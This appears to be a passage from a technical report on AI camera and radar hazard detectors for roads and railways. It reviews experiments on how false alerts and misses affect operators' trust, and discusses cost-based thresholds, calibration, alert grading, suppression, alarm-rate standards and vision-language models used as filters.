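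When an obstacle lay directly on the rails, the network that marks the track sometimes detected only fragments of them, probably because its training images included few such cases. When this happens, the software uses the last good outline of the track.

Giannico and colleagues tested the system on computer-generated scenes, in which they knew the exact distance to every object. Its average distance error was as low as 0.63 metres. That is a good result for measuring distance, but the test does not show how often the system would give a driver on a working line a false warning or fail to warn of a real hazard.

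Accuracy percentages have the same limitation. Staes reports over 90% accuracy at each Rutgers transit site, and 99% at the commuter rail sites, without defining accuracy. A system that wrongly detected an obstacle in 1% of clear pictures would be 99% accurate on them. At ten pictures a second, it would make 360 such errors an hour, although tracking would merge many of them into one warning. A railway could find out how many false warnings drivers would get per hour by running the system silently on ordinary trains. It could measure misses by placing dummies on a closed track in darkness and snow.

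## Experiments on ignored alarms and missed hazards

In a simulated airport security check, professional screeners ignored about half of a detector's true alerts for explosives that were hard to recognise. Railways and road authorities can seldom measure this, because they rarely find out which of the alerts their staff ignored were true. Experimenters decide when a hazard is present and when the detector makes a mistake, so they can count the true alerts people ignore and the hazards they overlook when there is no alert. In the main experiments, they scripted the detector's output instead of using a working AI system, so the results should apply to AI detectors that make similar errors.

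### False alerts compared with misses

In an experiment published in 2007, Dixon and colleagues tested 32 students at the University of Illinois. Each student used a joystick to hold a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that took some mental arithmetic to read. The student had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range, which happened in half of the 80 scored 30-second trials. One group had no detector. The other three groups had a detector that gave alerts in a synthesised voice, and the researchers told these students beforehand whether it was perfect or which kind of error it would make.

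| Group | Detector's record over 40 failures and 40 normal trials | Average response time after a true alert | Sensitivity of student and detector together (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | | 0.91 s (no alert) | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 40 hits | 0.41 s | 3.20 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 hits, 32 false alarms | 1.69 s | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | 8 hits, 32 misses | 0.37 s | 2.61 |

False alerts weakened compliance mainly by slowing students' responses. Students who had heard many false alerts took four times as long to respond to a true alert as students with the perfect detector, and longer than students who had to notice the failure by themselves. They still agreed with 93% of true alerts, so they probably used the extra time to check the gauge. Overall, they detected failures less well than students with no detector.

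False alerts also weakened reliance. The detector that was prone to false alarms never missed a failure, so students could safely have ignored the gauge until they heard the voice alert. But they were evidently watching it anyway, because their joystick errors before any alert averaged 243, compared with 98 to 131 for the groups with a perfect detector or none. Misses had a narrower effect. Students with the miss-prone detector also made more joystick errors (182), but they responded to its alerts as fast as the group with the perfect detector.

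Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alerts may damage trust in the whole system more than misses do, because a false alert is obvious at once, while a miss may go unnoticed for some time. The frequent voice alerts may also have been distracting in themselves.

These error rates were extreme, with one detector giving an alert in 80% of the normal trials and the other missing 80% of the failures. Each made only one kind of error, so students could completely trust the first detector when it was silent and the second when it gave an alert. Real detectors make both kinds of error. The groups were also small, with only about eight students each.

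Wiczorek and Meyer (2016), in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, used less extreme detectors. Their 72 students looked for the digit 3 in blurred pictures, helped by "target" and "no target" messages that were each right 60% or 80% of the time. Students could look at a picture again for a small penalty. When the researchers presented the task as cancer screening, students whose detector was prone to false alarms often looked again after both kinds of message, but when it was presented as sorting tissue, students with that detector looked again least of all. False alerts therefore seemed to reduce trust in "no target" messages only when the stakes felt high.

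Other results suggest that people treat false alerts and misses separately. In an experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students relied on silence equally whether 10% or 50% of the alerts were true. Schuler likewise found in *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (2024) that participants adjusted separately to the reliability of alerts and of silence. The evidence that false alerts reduce compliance is therefore much more consistent than the evidence that they reduce reliance on silence.

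### Ignoring alerts and checking them

Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments, with 256 students in total, to test whether people still ignore alerts when they can check them. The students played operators in a chemical plant. About six containers a minute passed a detector, and a red light meant the contents needed reworking. The students also had to order chemicals, which involved mental arithmetic, and earned money for both tasks.

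In every group, the detector caught 80% of the bad containers and gave a false alert for 40% of the good ones. The researchers varied only the share of bad containers, from roughly 5% to 82%, which gave the groups positive predictive values of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The students' behaviour differed greatly between groups although the detector stayed the same, so staff at a site where hazards are rare may reasonably treat a detector differently from staff at a site where they are common.

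In the first experiment, students had no way to check an alert. By the second half, they complied with about 16% of alerts when 10% were true, but with nearly all alerts when 70% or 90% were true. In the three groups where at most half of the alerts were true, 16 of the 35 students ignored more than 90% of alerts. Another 16 responded to some and ignored others, and three complied with almost every alert.

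Mixed responses were even more common in an older experiment. Bliss (1993), in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, found that about 90% of 138 students responded to alerts roughly as often as the alerts were true, a habit called probability matching. This is a poor strategy for an operator who cannot tell true alerts from false ones. If 30% of alerts are true, an operator who ignores them all is right 70% of the time, while one who responds to a random 30% is right only 58% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). Matching is never the best strategy for such an operator, even when missing a hazard is so harmful that it is best to respond to every alert.

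In the second experiment, students could open a picture that always showed whether the alert was true. Each check took about eight seconds, during which they could not order chemicals. Being able to check nearly eliminated ignored alerts. Of the 32 students in the two groups with the least reliable alerts, only two ignored more than half of their alerts in the second half of the session. Students made the right decision on 98% of alerts when one in ten was true, but on only 82% when seven in ten were, because they accepted many of the more reliable alerts without checking.

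Checking the alerts reduced the number of orders students placed. In the groups where half of the alerts or fewer were true, students placed about 19% fewer than similar groups in the first experiment.

The third experiment lengthened each check to about 14 seconds, which reduced checking only slightly. The fourth kept the shorter check but gave students a third task. Students ignored most alerts when only one in ten was true, but still checked most when three in ten were. The extra task did more to bring back the cry-wolf effect than the slower check did.

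The benefit also depended on a check that was always right. A quick camera check may likewise explain why extra false alerts did no measurable harm in the traffic simulator experiments. A control room loses much of this protection when fog hides the road or the camera points the wrong way, and may also lose it during its busiest hours.

### Airport screeners who ignored true alerts

Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, tested 122 airport security screeners on simulated X-ray images of cabin bags. The screeners had to find guns, knives, complete bombs and bare explosives. A simulated detector drew a red frame around anything that might be explosive, and the screener decided whether to send the bag for a search. Hügli describes the experiment and its results for three versions of the detector in *Science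 & Security Issue 25* (2021), a newsletter from the Swiss research centre CASRA.

| Detector | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Positive predictive value | Share of alerts that screeners complied with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to those in use at airports | 86% | 20% | 0.3 | 28% |
| Fewer false alarms | 60% | 5% | 0.5 | 48% |
| Active for only a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 0.3 | 32% |

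The share of alerts that screeners complied with was close to the share that were true. *Human-automation interaction in a simulated cabin baggage screening task*, the abstract of a talk on the experiment, interprets this as probability matching. The totals alone cannot prove that interpretation, because a screener who accepted every true alert and rejected every false one would also have complied with 30% of alerts when 30% were true.

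The screeners complied with true alerts more often than with false ones, and they cleared most of the false alerts from the detector with the 20% false alarm rate. But they also ignored about half of that detector's true alerts for bare explosives. Together, the screeners and the detector found fewer bare explosives than the detector flagged on its own.

Screeners did better with complete bombs, which have wires, a detonator and a power source that a trained person can recognise. A bare explosive often looks like a harmless lump of organic material. Screeners could look at the image after each alert, but for bare explosives they often could not tell from it whether the alert was correct. Looking again only helps if the operator can see something that distinguishes a true alert from a false one.

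Alerts at a real checkpoint may be even less reliable than those in the experiment. According to CASRA, only about 1–2% of X-ray pictures contain explosives, including the simulated ones that airports insert as tests. At that base rate, if a detector had an 86% detection rate and a 20% false alarm rate, only 4–8% of its alerts would be correct. CASRA recommends telling screeners to send every flagged bag for a search if fewer than half of alerts are correct. This would be practical with a false alarm rate of about 5%, but at 20% staff would have too many bags to search.

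### Watching cameras without a detector

People watching for rare events tend to miss more of them as time passes, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. This is one reason to install detectors. In the standard demonstration, from 1948, Norman Mackworth had Royal Air Force radar operators watch a clock-like pointer for an occasional double jump. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half-hour and a little over a quarter in later ones.

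Grier (2003) found evidence against the idea that watchers simply get bored and stop thinking about the task. The study used two tasks, one of them designed to encourage mindlessness by having participants press a button for each harmless event and hold back when the important one came. Performance fell over time in both tasks, and both produced the same high levels of workload and stress. Sustained watching appears to be hard work, so telling operators to concentrate harder is unlikely to solve the problem.

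Rare targets are also easier to miss, even in a short search. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to search artificial luggage pictures for a target. Volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did and 30% when one in a hundred did. Hazards on most roads and railways are much rarer than that.

Camera operators may also have too many pictures to watch. In one experiment, people detected 83% of events when watching four screens and 84% when watching nine, but only 64% when watching 16. Poorly configured technology can make the task harder. *Not the Usual Suspects*, a field study of 13 camera control rooms, lists it among the failures found through observation and interviews with 38 operators and 13 managers.

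### The claim about 20 minutes

Articles about video surveillance often make a much stronger claim, that after about 20 minutes an operator misses most of what happens on the screen. Security Buyer's *Editor's view* says the operator misses more than 90% of the information, and attributes the figure to unnamed research published "several years ago". *Surveillance is fun* (2005) gives a milder rule of thumb, that one person can watch six to eight screens for about 20 minutes before everything blurs.

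Other versions of the claim cite a source. The IAHSS Foundation's *Physical and Psychological Limitations*, written for hospital security staff, cites "Rhodes" for the claim that attention falls below suitable levels after 20 minutes. *The Human Ceiling*, a paper from the surveillance software company Ambient.ai, cites Mackworth's 1948 study and a 1999 publication from the US National Institute of Justice and Sandia National Laboratories.

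A 1999 guide to security technology for schools cites tests that Sandia ran about 20 years earlier, in which most people's attention fell well below acceptable levels after 20 minutes of watching monitors. The guide does not give the number of watchers or the share of events they missed, so readers cannot check what "acceptable" meant.

Mackworth's results contradict the 90% figure, since his watchers still caught nearly three quarters of the jumps in the second hour. People in the experiment with 16 screens also detected well over half of the events. There is good evidence that attention declines within the first half-hour, but none of these sources provides published data showing that operators then miss almost everything.

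Breaks are still sensible. European rules require airport screeners to take a break of at least ten minutes after about 20 minutes of continuous X-ray screening. *Human Factors of CCTV* (2012), a literature review that covers traffic and tunnel control rooms, recommends frequent breaks in line with ordinary guidance for screen work.

### When the detector misses or marks the wrong place

A detector can make up for failing attention, but it can also make operators complacent. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, the students with the miss-prone detector did not become complacent. They caught 95% of the failures that the detector missed, and their overall detection did not differ significantly from that of students with no detector, but their performance with the joystick suffered. They had little reason to become complacent, because they knew that the detector missed failures and it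 missed four out of five. A detector that catches nine hazards in ten gives operators much less practice at finding the ones it misses.

In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students checked almost none of the detector's silences when 98% were correct, but about 40% when 93% were correct. When they also had a third task, they checked only about 9% of the silences at the same 93%. The extra work thus removed most of the checks that could have caught the detector's misses. The students may have been too busy to check silences they doubted, rather than complacent, but in either case a hazard behind an unchecked silence would be missed.

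In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025), 112 professional screeners often found bombs that a simulated detector missed. The detector flagged 75% of complete bombs, but the screeners found 90–93% of all bombs. Even if they accepted every true alert, they must have found at least 60% of the bombs that the detector missed.

The experiment also tested alerts that marked the wrong place. The detector targeted only explosives, but in some pictures it framed a harmless object while a gun or knife lay elsewhere in the bag. Screeners who saw these misplaced alerts missed knives more often, by about eight percentage points, than screeners whose false alerts appeared only on bags without weapons. The effect was smaller and less consistent for guns, which are easier to recognise.

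The red frame may have drawn attention away from the rest of the picture, or screeners may have stopped searching once they had dealt with the alert. Huegli and colleagues cite other studies with similar effects. In some, radiologists gained less from misplaced computer marks than from correct ones, and in one, students missed most knives when the mark was misplaced. An alert about a stopped lorry could draw a control room worker's attention away from a pedestrian in the same camera picture, though these experiments did not test that.

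All screeners in the 2025 experiment had a detector, so the experiment did not test whether they would have found more knives without one. The 2020 experiment did include unaided screening. Screeners were good at finding complete bombs without help, and the detectors added little. Even with the detector that flagged only 21% of explosives, they found about 80% or more of the complete bombs.

Camera operators may find it harder than baggage screeners to make up for a detector's misses. A screener has to decide on every bag, so each image gets at least some attention. A camera operator with dozens of video feeds may never look at the one showing the hazard unless an alert points to it.

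### When AI advice gets worse

Detectors can deteriorate in service, for example when a camera slips out of position or the weather changes. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested whether people notice when AI advice gets worse and whether a warning helps. They ran two image-classification tasks, each once in a laboratory and once online, with a total of 61 students in the laboratory and 70 participants online. In one task, participants sorted geometric figures according to rules they did not know. In the other, they judged whether pictures were real or fake.

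Participants first classified the pictures alone. In a second session, they received advice that supposedly came from an AI but that the researchers had written. The advice became substantially less accurate during the middle part of the session. Participants received either neutral instructions or a warning to stay sceptical and review each piece of advice critically.

Participants reported more trust and less distrust after the advice got worse, whichever instructions they had received. The researchers had expected trust to fall. The sceptical instruction did not improve participants' decisions and appears to have made them worse. Peters and Scharlau relate this result to chatbots' general disclaimers, which also tell users to be careful without identifying which answers are wrong.

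A possible explanation is that participants had too little evidence of their own to judge the advice. Someone who doesn't know the rule for sorting a figure may reject good advice as readily as bad when told to be sceptical. This would fit the results for bare explosives, where screeners had reason to doubt the alerts but often could not tell which ones were true. An instruction to be careful is more likely to help an operator who can compare the alert with a clear camera picture or a second sensor.

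Reported trust also does not fully predict how people respond to alerts. In the 2025 screener experiment, average trust was about 3 on a seven-point scale in all three groups, but the groups complied with false alerts at different rates. A railway that surveys its staff about trust would therefore still need to record which alerts they act on.

### Professionals, students and short sessions

The two airport experiments provide the evidence from professionals about ignored true alerts, bombs that the detector missed and misplaced alerts. The findings about checking, workload and whether false alerts weaken reliance come mainly from students. Peters and Scharlau tested students and members of the public who had no professional training in the tasks. Professional operators may recognise false alerts better, but the screeners' results show that training does not prevent people from ignoring true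 ones.

As in the traffic simulator, hazards were far more common than in a control room. The gauge in the experiment by Dixon and colleagues failed 40 times in 40 minutes, whereas the system in the M25 radar trial reported about five new live-lane stops a day. Even the chemical plant with the fewest bad containers produced one every few minutes. Since people miss more targets when targets are rare, these experiments may underestimate how many hazards an operator would miss on a quiet night shift.

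In the student experiments on alerts, the scored part lasted about 40 minutes for Dixon and colleagues and 13 to 26 minutes for Manzey and colleagues. The 2025 screener session took about 90 minutes, including instructions and a break. People can learn within that time that most alerts are false, but such short sessions cannot show how responses change over months of needless alerts. With long experience, operators could ignore more alerts or learn which detectors are usually right.

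## Setting thresholds and sorting alerts

Operators respond to a detector partly according to how often its alerts are true, so the choice of threshold affects their behavior. An owner can set the threshold by weighing the consequences of false alerts against those of misses. The system can then grade, group, suppress, rank or filter alerts before an operator sees them. Most of these methods depend on knowing what the detector's scores mean, which takes some work to determine for neural networks.

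### A threshold based on costs

Suppose a detector estimates that the probability of a hazard is p. A false alert costs C_FA and a miss costs C_M, while correct alerts and correct silences cost nothing. Sending an alert costs (1 − p) × C_FA on average, because the alert is false with probability 1 − p. Staying silent costs p × C_M on average. Sending the alert is therefore cheaper when

(1 − p) × C_FA < p × C_M

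which rearranges to

p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_M)

In the invented road network with 100 sites, ten incidents a day and 297 alerts, if checking a false alert costs £2 of staff time and a miss costs £1,998, the system should send an alert whenever the probability of an incident exceeds 2/2,000, or 0.1%. The cost of a miss is an average over many breakdowns, most of which end without a crash, and it covers only the extra harm before somebody else reports the vehicle. If every alert automatically closed a lane, and a needless closure cost £500, the threshold would be 500/2,498, or 20%. The authority could use both thresholds with the same detector, showing the operator a picture at 0.1% and closing the lane at 20%.

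The rule applies to the weakest alert the system sends, which is much less likely to be true than the average one. On the invented network, 3% of alerts are true overall, but under the bell-curve assumption an alert that only just passes the threshold has about a 0.18% chance of being true. That is still above 0.1%, so the authority should lower the threshold slightly. The detector would then find 9.2 incidents a day instead of 9 and give about 450 false alerts instead of 288. Lowering the threshold until the detector caught 99% of incidents would be a mistake at these costs, because it would add about 5,600 false alerts to find one more incident a day, and the rule allows only 999.

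### How fatigue breaks the rule

This calculation assumes that a false alert costs £2, however many others the operator has received. Alarm fatigue makes this assumption wrong, because each false alert can also weaken the operator's response to later true ones.

Suppose operators act on 95% of true alerts when they receive 288 false ones a day, but on only 90% when they receive 450. At the original threshold they deal with about 8.6 incidents a day (9 × 0.95). At the lower threshold they deal with about 8.3 (9.2 × 0.90), although the detector finds more. A fall in the response rate from 95% to just under 93% would cancel the benefit of the lower threshold.

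Operators' responses may also slow abruptly as the share of true alerts falls. Manzey and colleagues cite a 1995 experiment in which people mostly responded quickly when at least 39% of alerts were true, but slowly when 25% were. If a detector is near the point where this happens, a small change in its threshold could make responses much slower.

False alerts can also make people rely less on the absence of an alert. Wiczorek and colleagues gave students red "threat" and green "no threat" signals while they searched blurred pictures. The green signals were right 90% of the time for both groups compared here. Students whose red signals were right 95% of the time relied on the green ones, but those whose red signals were right 75% of the time did not. Other experiments found no such effect.

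An owner can't look up how much harm lost trust does, but can measure how response rates change with the number of false alerts. Until the owner has those measurements, it can reasonably set a limit on workload instead and choose the threshold that gives the best detection within that limit. *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026) describes a roadworks detector tuned in a similar way, for the best overall performance with no more than five false events an hour. That limit would be far too high for each camera in a control room, since 100 cameras could produce 500 false alerts an hour.

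### What a confidence score means

The cost rule needs a probability, and a neural network's confidence score may not be one. Scores are calibrated if they match how often hazards are present, so that, for example, 20% of the checks that score 0.2 involve a real hazard. To test this, staff group past checks by score and count the real hazards in each group. They must include a random sample of low-scoring checks, which produced no alert and which nobody would otherwise review.

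Testing whether scores near a very low threshold are accurate takes a lot of data. If 10,000 checks each have a true 0.1% chance of involving a hazard, a reviewer should find about 10 hazards, but could easily find anywhere from 5 to 16 by chance.

Scores also depend on the base rate in the data used to calibrate them. Suppose a network's scores are perfectly calibrated on video clips, half of which show a hazard. A score of 0.83 then means odds of about five to one in favour of a hazard. On the invented road network, only one check in 28,800 involves an incident, so the same evidence gives a probability of about one in 5,900. The scores still rank the pictures usefully, but reading 0.83 as "83% likely" would be badly wrong. Changes in traffic have a similar but milder effect. If breakdowns become half as common, the odds of a hazard at any given score halve.

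A new season or camera changes the scores. Snow or low sun can raise the scores of pictures that show no hazard, and a replacement camera may show colours or edges that the network has not learned. In *Breaking Déjà Vu*, Waheed, Milford and colleagues (2026) tested software that matches a robot's camera picture to a stored picture of the same place. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, one method accepted 30% of the proposed matches in a collection with changes in weather and between day and night. It accepted 2% in a collection with severe seasonal changes, although well over half of the proposed matches in that collection were correct.

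### Choosing a threshold from known hazards

An owner who mainly wants to limit misses can set a threshold without turning scores into probabilities. Sandireddy did this in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026), using two public neural networks and 4,306 test pictures. With both networks at the common threshold of 0.5, one missed 17.3% of the pictures with fire or smoke and the other missed 8.4%.

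The method runs the detector on pictures of known hazards and sorts their scores from lowest to highest. With 199 pictures and a target of at most 5% misses, the tenth-lowest score becomes the threshold. If a new hazard picture comes from the same conditions, its score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the order, so the chance that it falls below the threshold is at most 10 in 200, or 5%.

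Sandireddy split the test pictures at random 200 times, setting the threshold on one half and measuring errors on the other. The average miss rate met the target in every setting, but stricter targets brought many more false alerts. The last column below converts the rates into a workload for a camera that the system checks once a minute.

| Target miss rate | False alarm rate | False alerts per camera per day |
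|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5–1.5% | 7–22 |
| 5% | 1.2–3.0% | 17–43 |
| 1% | 6.7–21.9% | 96–315 |

Many of the hazard-free test pictures show things that resemble fire or smoke, so an ordinary camera would probably give fewer false alerts. Even so, the last row shows that catching the final few hazards can add many false alerts. Some of the missed pictures scored zero because the network found nothing in them, and no useful threshold can recover those.

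The 5% target also held only on average. With the simplest scoring rule, both networks missed more than 8% of the pictures that showed smoke without fire, but caught nearly all those that showed both. Similarly, a railway that set one threshold for all obstacles could meet its target because trucks are easy to detect, while still missing too many people. It would need a separate test, and perhaps a separate threshold, for each type of hazard.

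A 1% target requires at least 99 known hazards, since with fewer the method would send an alert for every picture. Few sites record that many real incidents in a season, so owners would have to combine records from several sites or stage events. The method also gives no protection if conditions change, as Sandireddy warns, so staff should repeat the test whenever the camera, software or season changes.

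### Graded alerts

A binary alert hides whether the score was just above the threshold or far above it. A graded alert, which researchers call a likelihood alarm, shows the difference. For example, the subway baggage experiment in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* used four levels: danger, warning, possible-safe and safe.

The invented detector could divide its 297 daily alerts into two grades. If the upper grade starts at the score above which half the alerts are true, the result is roughly this:

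| Grade | Alerts per day | True alerts | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| Low | 285 | 3 | 1% |

The detector finds the same nine incidents, and the operator now knows which 12 alerts to check first. However, an operator who learned to ignore low-grade alerts would miss three of the nine, just as if the authority had raised the threshold. Low-grade alerts therefore need their own response, such as a check within five minutes.

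Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk note in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* that three-stage alarms can reduce the performance problems of binary ones. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019) attribute the benefit over low-threshold binary alarms to people responding differently to each stage and better distinguishing true alerts from false ones. They also suggest that people may simplify a four-stage system by treating the two lowest stages alike. Graded alerts showed no advantage over binary ones in experiments that made alerts harder to check. They look most promising where the operator is busy and can check quickly, and two stages above silence are a sensible start.

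### Grouping alerts and waiting for confirmation

Repeated alerts about one hazard, like those from England's motorway radar, give operators more work but no new information. Software can combine alerts that are close together in place and time, so that the operator deals with the hazard only once.

Grouping detections into one alert can hide a hazard if the operator has to accept or reject the whole group. *Case-Level Verification in Scanner-LLM Cascades* (2026) describes this problem in software security, where a scanner merged 91 suspected faults into about 30 alerts. A reviewer who could make only one decision per alert had to treat the true and false cases within it alike. On a road, an operator might dismiss a group because its first picture shows a shadow, and miss a pedestrian in the third. A system can reduce this risk by checking detections individually before grouping them, and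 by raising a new alert if a different kind of object appears.

Some duplicate information is useful. Dadashi, Wilson and colleagues (2016), in *Alarm handling for health monitoring*, watched operators in a London control room for railway power supplies. Their screens repeated a lot of information, and the operators often used the repetition to confirm a fault, such as by comparing two displays after a circuit breaker failed. A grouped alert should therefore still show how many sensors detected the hazard, and which ones.

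A system can also wait to raise an alert until it has detected a hazard in several video frames. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) attributes most of its reduction in false alarms to such checks. Zimmer and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Critical Learning for Long-Tail Events*, required an accident detector on a test stretch of German motorway to score at least 0.8 in three consecutive frames. Three frames take a fraction of a second, so this barely delays the alert. But frames so close together are nearly identical, and a shadow that causes a false detection in one will often do so in the next two. Waiting ten seconds would filter out more passing disturbances but delay the alert further.

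The roadworks detector uses two thresholds to stop its output from flickering. It switches on when the score reaches 0.7 and off only when the score falls to 0.45, so a score that wavers between 0.65 and 0.75 produces one alert instead of dozens.

### Suppressing alerts in known conditions

Many nuisance alerts come from planned work. Dadashi and colleagues found that testing and maintenance set off spurious alarms in the railway power control room. Honeywell reports that alarms at the Sizewell nuclear power plant in England followed a daily and weekly pattern, which suggested the same cause. Software there could downgrade certain alarms to information depending on the state of the plant, group related alarms, and let operators temporarily remove an alarm that kept repeating. Without these measures, the plant would have averaged about 6,500 alarms a day.

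On roads and in stations, the software could take similar information from the roadworks schedule or the timetable. But every suppression rule also creates misses. The M25 trial radar withheld alerts for some stopped vehicles by design, and a car that breaks down beside roadworks is still in danger. Shelving, where an operator temporarily removes an alert, is safer if it ends automatically. *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) Safety Centre, includes a time limit in its definition of shelving.

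SINTEF's *Principles for alarm systems design*, from Norway, uses "filtering" to mean something more drastic, where the operator cannot find the alarm anywhere in the system. The Washington Metro's removal of "ghost trains" fits that description. Owners should log suppressed alerts, show operators which detectors are off, and count any hazard whose alert was suppressed as a miss when they report the detection rate.

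### Ranking by urgency

When several alerts are waiting, the operator should usually start with the one where a quick response prevents the most harm. That depends on how likely the hazard is, how serious it would be and how soon it could hurt someone. A 10% chance of a person on the track with a train one minute away should come before a car that is certainly in an emergency area, even though ranking by confidence score alone would put the car first.

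Ranking alerts doesn't reduce their number, so an overloaded operator may never reach the bottom of the list. Ranking also stops working if too many alerts have top priority. The IChemE guidance recommends that about 80% of the alarms operators receive should be low priority, 15% medium and 5% high.

*Why is alarm management an issue?*, from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, says every alarm should have a defined response and leave enough time to carry it out. An alert without a defined response probably belongs in a maintenance report. The litter alerts at Willesden Green would have failed this test.

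### Limits on alerts per operator

The best-known limits come from factories and power stations. EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, first published its guide to alarm systems, EEMUA 191, in 1999, and EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024) is the fourth edition. Two standards for the process industries, ISA 18.2 and IEC 62682, are aligned with it. The IChemE Safety Centre brings their targets together:

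| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per operator console in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | More than 2.5% |
| Share of all alarms from the ten most frequent | Under 1% | More than 5% |

An alarm flood starts when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes. The target for the average rate is 144 alarms a day, or one every ten minutes, which assumes that an operator needs about that long to assess a problem, correct it and see the plant recover. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compares this target with averages of 1,200 alarms a day in oil and gas, 1,500 in petrochemicals and 2,000 in power generation.

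Stanton and colleagues, in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, found experimental support for limiting the rate of alarms. Alarms arrived every one, four or eight seconds, and participants had to pick out the targets, which made up 2%, 6% or 10% of the total. The rate of arrival affected how well they detected targets, but the share of targets did not. Participants were sorting alarms, not deciding whether to trust a detector, so the results do not contradict the cry-wolf experiments and are better evidence about overload than about fatigue.

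EEMUA reports that trainers in rail and transport have used its guide, and RSSB, Britain's rail safety body, has its own *Human factors good practice guide to managing alarms and alerts*. The IChemE guidance warns other industries to adapt the numbers, and cases on roads and railways show why. The Washington Metro's controllers received about 2.6 track-circuit alarms per console every ten minutes, which counts as poor. But a low average doesn't prove that operators are coping. The M25 radar trial produced only 0.4 alerts every ten minutes for the whole control room, well within the target, yet operators failed to investigate almost half of them in time, even after the team added a sound.

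The assumed ten minutes is also too long for a glance at a camera picture and may be too short for stopping and inspecting a train. An owner can calculate a better limit by timing the whole response, including radio calls and records, and deciding what share of a shift responses may take up. For detectors prone to bursts of alerts, such as England's radar, the limit on peak alerts matters more than the limit on the average.

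### A second detector that screens the alerts

A second AI model can also reduce false alerts by checking each alert and discarding those it classifies as false. Suppose such a filter on the invented network keeps 95% of true alerts and 10% of false ones.

| | True alerts per day | False alerts per day | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the filter | 9 | 288 | 3% |
| After the filter | 8.6 | 29 | 23% |

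The operator receives about 37 alerts a day instead of 297, but the filter discards a real hazard about every two days, which lowers the whole system's detection rate from 90% to 85.5%. The filter still does better than raising the original threshold would, because it adds information. On the bell-curve assumption, if the threshold were raised until only 29 false alerts a day remained, the detector would find only 7.4 incidents a day.

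Whether the filter is worthwhile depends on how many true alerts operators act on. At £2 a check it saves about £520 a day, but at £1,998 a miss the hazards it discards cost about £900 a day, so under the simple cost rule the authority should not install it. Accounting for fatigue can reverse that result. If operators acted on 90% of true alerts before, they would need to act on about 95% of the remaining ones to deal with as many incidents. The experiments on ignored alerts make such an improvement plausible when the share of true alerts rises from 3% to 23%, but the authority would have to measure it.

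The filter could also sort alerts without discarding any. Those it accepts would go to the top of the operator's list, and the rest would stay below for a later check.

### Tests of vision-language models as filters

Vision-language models, which accept images and text, are the obvious candidates for this work. They can answer a question such as "Is there a stopped vehicle in this lane?" Tests in 2025 and 2026 suggest that they can remove many false alerts but discard too many real events to be left unsupervised.

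*AI4Fire* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on 224 pictures from wildfire cameras, half of them with smoke. The models found smoke in only 51–64% of the smoky pictures and wrongly reported it in at most 2.4% of the others. Adding a reference picture for comparison raised detection to 55–74% and false reports to as much as 6%. A filter that kept 64% of true alerts would discard more than three of the nine that the invented network produces each day. The loss might be smaller in practice, because a filter receives only pictures that a detector has already flagged, and the smoke in those is probably easier to see.

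*Refining Time Series Anomaly Detectors using Large Language Models* (2025) tested large language models as filters for alarms from a system that looks for unusual patterns in measurements over time. The model that removed the most false alarms also rejected almost a fifth of the real anomalies, while another model accepted every alarm.

Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues (2026), in *VESSI*, used small models to pick out frames from surveillance videos for human review. The most reliable model cut review time by more than 85% and flagged something in just over 66% of videos. The main collection consisted of videos labelled as showing crimes, so the model flagged nothing in up to a third of them. The labels covered whole videos, so some of the flagged frames may not have shown the crime.

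There is less evidence from railways. In *CogRail* (2026), the best of five openly available models correctly answered 48% of questions about the position, movement and threat of possible intruders. The models had no special training for the task and are now well behind the leading models, so the result is a poor guide to current systems. But it does show that a railway should test a general-purpose model on its own pictures before trusting it.

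Owners also have to decide what to do when the model gives no clear answer. Cavasin and colleagues treated "unclear" as no alert, while Waheed and colleagues kept a match if the model refused to answer or gave an invalid response. For a hazard detector, keeping the alert is safer. The model also has to respond in time. The two strongest models in the place-matching test took about two and seven seconds per pair of pictures, which is acceptable for detecting a car stopped on a motorway but too slow for warning a train driver.

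### Errors that both stages share

A filter, like a second sensor at a level crossing, helps most when it makes different mistakes from the detector. If both use the same camera picture, both may mistake a reflection for a person. The filter's error rate on ordinary pictures can then understate its error rate on false alerts, because those are pictures the detector has already misclassified. If a filter wrongly accepts 2% of ordinary clear pictures but 40% of the detector's false alerts, about 115 false alerts a day would remain on the invented network, instead of the six that the 2% figure implies. Even if the filter kept 95% of true alerts, only 7% of the remaining alerts would be true.

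Poor image quality can also weaken both stages at once. *Zero-Shot Traffic Accident Detection via a Coarse-to-Fine VLM-Tracking Pipeline* (2026) combined an object detector with a vision-language model to locate crashes in real traffic footage. At night, or when the video was heavily compressed, the detector became less confident, and the system gave the model frames without the detector's guidance. The model then tended to place the crash near the middle of the frame. An average detection rate would hide a pattern in which most missed hazards occur on dark, wet nights.

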